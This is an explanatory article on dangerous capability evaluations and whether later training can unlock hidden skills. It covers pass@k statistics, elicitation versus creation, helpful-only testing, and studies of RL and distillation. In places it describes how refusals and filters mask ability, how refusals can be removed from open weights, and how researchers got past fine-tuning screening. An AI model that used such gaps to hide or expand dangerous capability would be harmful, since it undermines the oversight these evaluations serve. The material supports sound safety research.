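# Should dangerous capability evaluations assume that post-training can unlock much more?

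## What does a dangerous capability evaluation test, and why does later training matter?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as producing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The leading AI companies run these tests before they release a model. The results influence whether they release it, who gets access, and what safeguards they use.

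However, a developer may train its model further after the test. Customers may too, if the developer sells that service, and so can anyone with suitable hardware if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour). A test result describes one version of a model, with whatever tools the testers gave it, so how much reassurance a low score offers depends on how much more capable further training could make the model.

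### How a model is made

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first and usually the broadest is pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text and other data and learns to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise, on average over the whole collection,

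$$\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is a token (a word or piece of a word) and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The product is a base model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, traces a model's knowledge of language and facts to this stage, along with the beginnings of its ability to reason. What a base model does by default is continue a text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions.

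All training after that point is post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of worked examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response. The model still learns to predict tokens, but only its predictions of the response tokens are scored. It learns the form of a useful answer and can also learn specialised material, as when a developer trains a general model on a large body of radiological images.

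Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the worked answers. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. In symbols, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

the average reward $r$ over responses $y$ that the model itself produces to a prompt $x$. The reward may come from human preferences, but in mathematics and programming a computer can do the marking. A common arrangement, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes, is to reward code that passes unit tests, short programs that check whether other programs behave correctly. The developers of Mellum 2, a recent language model, went further and used only tasks with an unambiguous automatic check. As they explain in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this spared them from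 training a separate model to do the grading, whose errors might have drowned out the useful signal. They ran the process twice, from two different fine-tuned versions, and got two products, one of them trained on harder problems that call for long reasoning. A set of tasks, tools and an automatic grader of this kind goes by the name of RL environment.

The later stages matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

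### What the tests measure and what follows from a result

Evaluators can't carry out a biological attack to test how much a model would help with one, so they use substitutes. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several kinds. One common type compares a new model with models that evaluators have already tested. Others test for particular abilities whose lack holds an attacker back, or simulate a threat scenario under safe conditions.

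Biology evaluations illustrate this mixture. In its September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. It also had specialists in biological and chemical defence work with the model on attack scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. So the model outscored experts on the questions, but the biologists who worked with it typically found it more useful for saving time than for exceptional insight. Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging risk. OpenAI's newest tests come closer to practical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner,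 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which the model had to carry out laboratory procedures in simulation, on three harmless organisms.

Developers use evaluation scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have committed in advance to act. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic was not fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, so it treated the model as if it did and applied the corresponding protections, including automatic filters that run during use and security against theft of the weights. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, citing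 weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

OpenAI works in a similar way in cybersecurity. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It also restricted access to the strongest cyber tools, which somewhat hinders legitimate defenders, as Axios reported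 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released, but under stricter conditions.

### From "failed the test" to "cannot do it"

A model that finds and exploits a flaw in a test environment has shown that it can exploit that sort of flaw. Failure is harder to interpret, and a finding such as "does not reach CB-2" rests on failures. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. Trying to get the best out of a model, by prompting, tools, extra computation or training, is called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI,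 argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about a test set-up.

Refusals are the simplest way for an evaluation to go wrong, because developers train released models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal scores the same as inability. In a test described in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the fully trained model refused to run a covert influence campaign, which left its ability unknown. Anthropic therefore also tested a "helpful-only" version without the safety training, which fell well short of running a campaign by itself. Filters outside the model can also hide its ability. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. In the June 2026 generation, Anthropic found that Mythos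 5 scored far ahead of the older Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, while Fable 5 scored about level with Opus 4.8 because its filters passed cyber requests to that older model. Testing only Fable 5 would therefore have badly underestimated the underlying model.

This is the main argument for testing a model before its safeguards are added. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to test both with and without safeguards, because the two tests measure different things. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be safe enough to offer through a guarded interface, but not to release as open weights, because the refusals can be removed. In a small demonstration on models from 2024, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%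 on chemistry questions. When the researchers reworded the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal.

Helpful-only testing also has limits. Anthropic saw even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refuse or underperform. More importantly here, removing refusals adds no skill, so the test shows what the model can already do but not what it could do after further training.

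Weak tools and too few attempts can hide just as much. Barnett and Thiergart recount a standard example from a few years ago, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a security benchmark. A team then improved the scaffolding, the program around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps. With no change to its weights, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An attacker can often easily check whether an exploit works and run the model again if it doesn't, which is why researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. In wet-lab biology, a failed attempt costs far more, so a low success rate is a more serious obstacle.

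Poor elicitation is still a concern with current models. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card* agreed that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but suspected poor elicitation in one of the automated tests and thought the verdict relied too heavily on a few human experts.

Further training is a different problem because it changes the model itself. Evaluators can anticipate some of it by fine-tuning the model on the relevant skill before they test it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that includes this among its methods and ties the effort to the resources of the attackers the company has in mind. The paper credits the policy for this but points out that the policy does not specify how much computation goes into the fine-tuning. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether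 the evaluators used as much computation as a serious attacker would.

Developers themselves also keep improving their models. In November 2026, two months after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a model trained specifically to find and confirm exploitable flaws. The *GPT-6 Cyber* announcement calls it "a major leap in security research". The model rightly came with its own system card, because nobody could have inferred its abilities directly from the September results for a general-purpose model.

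### Who can train the model further

The developer can do the most to improve the model. It has the base model, the data, the staff and the means to build a leading system from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It can repeat any stage of training and test the model again, and developers normally alternate between post-training and testing. For the developer, an evaluation therefore has to remain valid only until the next one, provided that the next one takes place before anyone inside or outside the company uses the improved model.

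A customer with fine-tuning access is in a much weaker position, because the customer only supplies training examples while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The developer can therefore screen the data and monitor how people use the fine-tuned model. Bowen and colleagues point to several studies in which researchers got past the screening. Even then, the customer can use only the training methods on offer, and the developer can withdraw the service.

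Theft removes those controls. A thief who copies the weights can train them in any way, but needs the chips, data and know-how to do it, so it matters a great deal who the thief is. Barnett and Thiergart report expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of frontier models, and states are also the thieves best able to exploit them. They think evaluators can probably get more out of a model than an amateur can, but perhaps not more than a state. But they grant that as long as a model does not much exceed human ability, a state may find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to spend heavily on improving a stolen model.

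Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the people who might train it further range from students to governments, and none of them need to steal it. The developer cannot recall the weights, and nobody monitors what people do with them. Some forms of training are cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the reasoning of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and describes work that used as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation copies from a stronger model, it spreads existing abilities and cannot by itself surpass the best models. The evaluation's conclusions must also hold against training methods invented after the evaluators ran it, and the developer will have no later version of the release in which to correct a mistake.

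### Two views of what further training can add

On one view, post-training mostly brings out skills the model already gained in pre-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, calls the method "a sculptor, not a source." Some of the skills that matter may be latent, meaning the model can show them only rarely or under special conditions. If so, an evaluator who removes refusals, supplies good tools and allows many attempts should catch most of them. Later training would then make the model more reliable at things the evaluator had already seen it do.

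The opposing view is that post-training can add a great deal of capability that no test of the released model would reveal, however long the evaluator spent on it. If so, the evaluator needs to know how much training each likely actor could pay for and how much capability that training would add.

The two are hard to distinguish. The same book that denies that reinforcement learning is a source of capability also says it teaches judgement that no earlier stage can teach, such as when to search again, which path to commit to and when to stop. A model that knows every step of a long task but cannot string the steps together will fail a test of the whole task. If training fixes that, observers will disagree about whether it made an old skill reliable or added a new one.

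## How can a new skill be told apart from a latent one?

To find out whether training taught a model a new skill or only made a rare success common, researchers usually have the earlier version of the model try the task many times. It should eventually succeed if the skill was latent and never succeed if the skill was absent, but in practice a latent skill can take a very large number of attempts to appear.

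### Counting rare successes

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ at each independent attempt. The chance that it fails $k$ times in a row is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$ in advance. Evaluators therefore let the model make $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ successes, and compute

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

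The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts, picked from the $n$, that contain only failures. For example, one success in 256 attempts gives a pass@10 estimate of 10/256, or about 4%. Researchers then average the result over all the tasks in a test. The formula comes from the paper that introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that making only $k$ attempts and checking them gives results that vary a lot from run to run. The formula's estimate is right on average, provided the attempts are independent.

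Take a model that succeeds at a task in 0.2% of attempts, and suppose that training lifts the rate to 60%.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a success before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 10 | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 40% | almost 100% |
| 1,500 | 95% | almost 100% |

Two evaluators could describe the same model and the same training differently, depending on how many attempts they made before training. An evaluator who made ten would almost certainly have seen no successes and would now report a new ability. One who made 1,500 would probably have seen the skill already and would report a large gain in reliability.

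A single value of $k$ can also mislead in other ways. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, from one attempt to 256, because training may raise first-attempt accuracy but lower the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, if the model stops using unusual approaches that used to solve a few hard problems. The paper therefore subtracts the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's. The difference is positive if repeated attempts now solve more problems than before and negative if they solve fewer, regardless of first-attempt accuracy.

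### What a model can reach on a finite budget

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce on a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Post-training that makes behaviours within this set more likely is elicitation (a narrower use of the word than the general effort to get the best out of a model), while post-training that enlarges the set is creation. The budget must be finite because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost every sequence of tokens, so without a limit the base model could nearly always have produced the solution.

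The name of the training method does not settle which of the two has happened. Supervised fine-tuning sounds like mere imitation, but if the worked examples come from a stronger model, they can bring in behaviour that the weaker model would never have produced. Reinforcement learning sounds like discovery, but developers often penalise the model for straying from its starting point, and then it may discover very little. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best achievable distribution over responses is

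$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability for response $y$, $R$ is the reward and $Z$ rescales the total to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Going from 0.2% to 60% multiplies the odds by about 750, which takes a $\beta$ of roughly 0.15. So reweighting alone can account for a jump that looks like a new ability. It can do nothing for a response whose starting probability is zero.

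Li and Liu also describe behaviour behind a "barrier", which the model can reach only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Extra attempts rarely help because nearly all of them fail along the way. Training can cross a barrier if it includes something that preserves partial progress, such as a search over half-finished solutions, rewards for useful intermediate steps, or tools that supply missing information. Li and Liu count this as creation. They therefore answer the objection that RL plainly does discover new strategies by agreeing that it can, but not through the reward alone.

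Whether post-training elicits a skill or creates it depends partly on how many attempts someone can make. A skill with a 0.2% success rate is effectively out of reach in ten attempts, but not for someone who has 1,500. The distinction also depends on the sampling settings and on whether anyone can recognise one good answer among hundreds of bad ones. Li and Liu accept these limits. They offer accessible support as an aid to diagnosis, but give no unique way to estimate it.

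Whether a skill counts as new depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. That dependence would be a serious defect in a theory of what models know, but it is closer to an advantage in a safety evaluation because attackers can also make only so many attempts, usually far more at an exploit than at a laboratory procedure. Still, a claim that post-training created a skill is incomplete without the number of attempts in which the earlier model failed to show it.

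### Three starting points for training

Two models can both fail a task completely and still respond very differently to the same training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that nobody can say whether RL creates capabilities without first measuring the model it starts from. Qu proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete, correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs the component skills when it does not have to put them together itself. They give three regimes:

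| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | What further training should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Present | RL makes success much more frequent, with little gain at large $k$ |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or unseen | Present | RL can raise both first-attempt success and success at large $k$, but only if it hits on some complete solutions |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or unseen | Missing or unreliable | RL alone has little to work with, so the developer must first supply the missing skills |

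Breaking into a server might require finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and then gaining administrator rights. A model that occasionally does all of this unaided is in the amplification regime. If it can do each step on request but never completes the whole sequence, it is composition-limited. If it cannot write the exploit even when someone points out the flaw, it is acquisition-limited.

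To tell these cases apart, an evaluator starts with correct solutions from an independent source, such as human experts or a stronger model, and splits them into steps. For full-solution support, the evaluator samples the base model repeatedly and computes pass@k at the largest affordable $k$, then checks some of the successes by hand to see how many rest on bad reasoning. For primitive coverage, the evaluator gives the model the correct state of the work just before each step and tells it which operation to perform. If $q_j$ is its success rate on step $j$, coverage is

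$$\hat{c} = \min_j q_j$$

the rate on the weakest step, since one missing skill can block the entire solution. Qu adds a "handoff curve", for which the evaluator supplies the first $t$ steps of a correct solution and records how often the model finishes the rest. If it seldom succeeds from the beginning but often does so after a few steps of help, its trouble probably lies in choosing and connecting the steps. The evaluator fixes the thresholds between regimes before training begins, and sets the one for support with an eye to how many attempts the training run will make.

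The regimes also suggest what a developer or attacker would have to do next. In the composition-limited case, RL that rewards only complete success may never produce a reward. Worked examples of whole solutions, easier practice tasks or partial credit can get learning started, and in Qu's small synthetic experiments a few hundred examples were sometimes enough. In the acquisition-limited case, the developer first has to teach the missing skills through supervised fine-tuning, distillation or further training on broader data. Evaluators should therefore worry most about composition-limited models, which score zero on the full task just as acquisition-limited ones do but may need much less training to succeed.

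Sometimes a model solves the whole task but fails the tests of its supposed components. Qu treats this as a sign that the measurement is flawed. The model may have used a different method, memorised the answer or found a shortcut.

Primitive coverage is the weaker half of the scheme. It takes the lowest success rate on any step, so it ignores how long the task is. A model that manages every step 90% of the time has a coverage of 0.9 whether there are two steps or twenty, but if errors are independent and it cannot correct them, it will complete all twenty steps only about 12% of the time. Isolated tests can also miss skills. Some of Qu's models failed a test of one operation but still used it correctly inside complete solutions. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that coverage adds any predictive power beyond full-solution support. Coverage will also be harder to measure on real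 tasks than on the synthetic ones, because people can break real tasks down in many ways.

### More attempts or more steps

Pass@k treats each attempt as a single unit. That suits a mathematics problem, where the model writes out an answer and stops. An agent, by contrast, acts, sees the result and acts again, so its success also depends on how many rounds it gets. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore define PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds when each run allows at most $T$ rounds of interaction. If $c_T$ of $n$ runs succeed at that limit, the estimate is

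$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c_T}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With $T=0$ the agent has no tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

Their argument for the second number rests on questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to look up the film to learn the director's name before it can look up the director. If it gets one search per run, a hundred runs give it a hundred first searches, because no run can use what another found. Much of hacking has the same structure, since an intruder has to see what is running on a network before deciding what to attack. An evaluator who stops an agent after twenty steps therefore learns little about what it could do in two hundred, even after running the test many times.

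The measure separates two effects of training, which Zhai and colleagues call efficiency improvement and capability expansion. Efficiency improvement means that the agent more reliably solves a problem it could already solve at the same $T$. Capability expansion means that it solves a problem it could not have solved before training with any number of attempts.

The argument about searches holds for strategies that need two searches, but test questions meant to require two can sometimes be answered with one. With a single search, the untrained agent in the paper answered 67% of the two-step questions at least once in 64 runs, compared with 77% with up to five searches. Each question came with only ten paragraphs to search, so a loosely worded query could plausibly turn up the second fact directly.

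Extra rounds can also lower performance. Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as $T$ rises, but the proof assumes that an agent stops using rounds once it has found the answer. On questions that compare two things, the untrained agent's first-attempt success fell from 32% with two rounds to 19% with five. Evaluators should therefore test several round limits and not assume that the highest one gives the best performance.

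### Lucky guesses and unlucky settings

When $k$ is large, a model can succeed by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten blind guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper that shares its main title with the one above, describes a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model gave the right answer to every one at least once.

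Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but Cover@0.2 is 100% for the first and 50% for the second, and Cover@0.8 is 0% for the first and 50% for the second. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ that concentrate near zero as $k$ grows. So at large $k$, pass@k mostly measures whether a model ever solves a problem and is barely affected by how often it does.

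Another approach is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts. In response, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if a second language model also judged the reasoning behind it sound. On two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model then no longer caught up, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was much less clear on easier sets. Because the judging model also makes mistakes, they ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

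How much this matters depends on the task. Guessing can ruin a multiple-choice biology test but is much less of a problem for exploits, because few exploits work by chance, and one that works does its damage whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound. The right value of $k$ also depends on the task. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, so that the score reflects reasoning and not repeated guessing. That range is sensible for ranking mathematics models, but 32 attempts would reveal the 0.2% skill only about 6% of the time.

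Sampling settings also matter. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If it is too low, the model keeps giving the same answer, so extra attempts add little. If it is too high, long solutions become incoherent. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens at every step. If a solution needs one of the discarded tokens, the model cannot produce that solution in any number of attempts.

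Giving both models the same sampling settings does not make the comparison fair, because RL tends to make a model's output less varied. A temperature that suits one model may make the other perform worse. Zhai and colleagues sampled only at a temperature of 0.7, and they list testing other temperatures among their most important next steps.

A prompt can completely hide a skill that a model has. "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable replies, including "4" and "a simple addition problem", and the prompt doesn't show a base model which one the grader will accept. A low score may then reflect an unclear answer format, which a single example in the prompt could fix.

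### Zero or merely very small

Even with perfect settings, no number of failures proves that a skill is absent. After 64 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as 4.6% (at the 95% confidence level), and after 256 it could be as high as 1.2%. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% takes about 1,500 failures, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. An RL run that makes millions of attempts could still produce successes that rare and reinforce them.

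One of Qu's models, Google's small Gemma-3-1B, solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each before RL. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. RL raised its success rate on the test problems to about 48%. Anyone who relied on the test score would have concluded that the model had no correct solutions for RL to reinforce.

The same uncertainty can make an agent's abilities appear to have expanded when they have not. Zhai and colleagues count a problem as solvable if the agent succeeds at least once in 64 runs. Suppose two identical agents each solve a problem 2% of the time. There is a 40% chance that exactly one of them will succeed within 64 runs and so appear to have a skill the other lacks. Over many problems these accidents should roughly cancel out, but a difference of a few problems is weak evidence of expansion.

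### Measuring what training has to supply

Since latent and absent skills can look the same before training, some researchers measure how much the training has to put in. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this for supervised fine-tuning. They show the model $n$ worked examples one after another. Before it trains on each, they record its loss $\ell$, which measures in bits how surprising it finds the correct answer. They then subtract the average loss $L_{\text{test}}$ of the finished model on new examples:

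$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ for the final weights. The total, called the excess description length, estimates how much generally useful information the model has learned from the examples. If the skill was latent, a few examples are enough to show the model what to do, and the total stays small relative to the improvement. If the skill was absent, the model keeps predicting new examples poorly for much longer.

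As the training set grows, the information gained per example falls steadily for a latent skill but can rise at first for a new one, because the model cannot generalise until it has seen enough of the skill's parts. In a control experiment that Donoway and colleagues summarise, teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand cut the information it needed for the later task by a factor of 10 to 100.

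Unlocking a latent skill can take very little training. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the skill is already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that training may change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. For safety, knowing how much training a skill requires is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is latent, because an attacker with little data and computing power may be able to unlock a latent skill but not teach a missing one.

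The method's result depends on the training procedure, and the first few examples may teach only the format of the answers, which can obscure the pattern. Donoway and colleagues have not extended the method to reinforcement learning, the form of post-training at the centre of the dispute. To calculate the figure, an evaluator must carry out the training, and for a dangerous skill that means first assembling the dangerous examples.

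## What is the evidence that post-training mainly surfaces existing skills?

The evidence is strongest for small and medium-sized models trained briefly with RL on mathematics and programming. With enough attempts, these models usually solve about as many problems before the training as after it. In separate experiments, researchers deliberately hid a skill in a model and usually recovered it with a few worked examples. None of this work covers training at the scale of the leading developers, and the gains can be large even where RL only surfaces existing skills.

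### From style to elicitation

The idea is older than RL on mathematics problems. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned a pre-trained model into a good assistant with about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

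Later work kept only part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that a model's style stops improving after as few as 100 examples, while its reasoning keeps improving with more. Critics concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replies that nobody had properly defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and instead measures the length of the program needed to get a given performance from a model. For two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, strong performance was already possible after pre-training, but post-training made it possible with much shorter programs. On this account, post-training makes an existing ability easier to use. This gives safety evaluators little reassurance, because the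 difficulty of using an ability may be all that keeps an attacker from it.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether post-training mainly surfaces existing skills by intervening inside models at different stages of training. The hypothesis held for how the models represent a text, but not for the models as a whole. Post-training also changed weights in the early layers and how the model uses the text when answering a question, which affected the quality of its judgements.

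Nathan Lambert, who has written a book on post-training, accepts the first half of the hypothesis but rejects the word "superficial". His Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, written around the time of Claude 3.7, compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the season with. Post-training is like the aerodynamic and other adjustments that then give the team most of its extra speed. Lambert's team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged. He counts the last, high-quality stretch of pre-training as post-training, so some of those 13 points may not come from fine-tuning or RL.

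Lambert's main argument is that RL on a few thousand problems could hardly teach a model mathematics from nothing, so the model must already have had the skill. Developers once tried to teach models mathematics with up to 14 million worked examples, and RL now gets much further with far fewer problems. But the number of problems understates how much training RL involves, because the model attempts each one many times. In one run described below, 2,000 problems yielded about 460,000 graded attempts. Lambert also grants that post-training can teach new skills, and that the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

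### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this account directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME. They also tested programming and mathematical questions about images, but the starting models in those two areas had already had some post-training, so those comparisons measure the effect of RL alone, not of post-training as a whole.

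The RL-trained models scored higher than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME, one RL-trained model was nearly 30 points ahead at one attempt but still lost its lead as attempts increased.

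Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. They used GRPO, a common RL algorithm that scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem.

| Stage of training | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
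| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the first-attempt gain came early in training, while most of the loss in coverage came later. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms. At 256 attempts, three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model on these problems, and all six slightly exceeded it on MATH500, an easier benchmark. These results are stronger evidence that RL did not noticeably widen the range of problems the model can solve than that RL narrows it. Whether RL narrows that range depends on how long training lasts.

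The same figures show that surfacing existing skills can by itself improve performance a lot. RL nearly tripled first-attempt success, but the trained model still solved only 28% of problems on the first try, while the base model could solve 69% given 256 tries. A better training method could more than double that 28% using only problems the base model can already solve. Evaluators who think post-training mainly surfaces existing skills, and who have measured only first-attempt success, should therefore expect large gains from later training.

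To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, and the checks may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, then reaches the right answer only because a second error of 100 cancels the first.

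The starting models also overtook the RL-trained ones in programming, which is firmer evidence than mathematics because a program hardly ever passes a full set of unit tests by luck. The mathematics evidence still faces a serious objection, because the base model no longer caught up on AIME when Wen and colleagues graded more strictly.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a list of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

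Their last test asked whether the base model would plausibly have written the RL-trained model's solutions itself. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds the tokens of a text predictable on average. If the model gives a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens the probability $P(y \mid x)$ as an answer to a problem $x$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = P(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

To the base model, the RL-trained model's solutions were about as predictable as the most predictable of its own. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning. This is the weakest part of their case, because they used only two problems and their measure, perplexity, averages over tokens, which can hide a few unlikely tokens that the solution depends on. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains five tokens that the base model would each generate only once in a thousand times.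 Its perplexity is only about 3.5% higher than if those five were certain, but the whole solution is $10^{15}$ times less likely.

Sampling settings explain only a small part of the main result. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little but did not close the gap.

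Distillation had the opposite effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model, and the resulting student stayed well ahead of the base model however many attempts both received. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns that the student lacked, though they tested only one student. The result matters most for models that trail the frontier, because anyone who can obtain a stronger model's reasoning may be able to train them beyond what repeated testing would have revealed.

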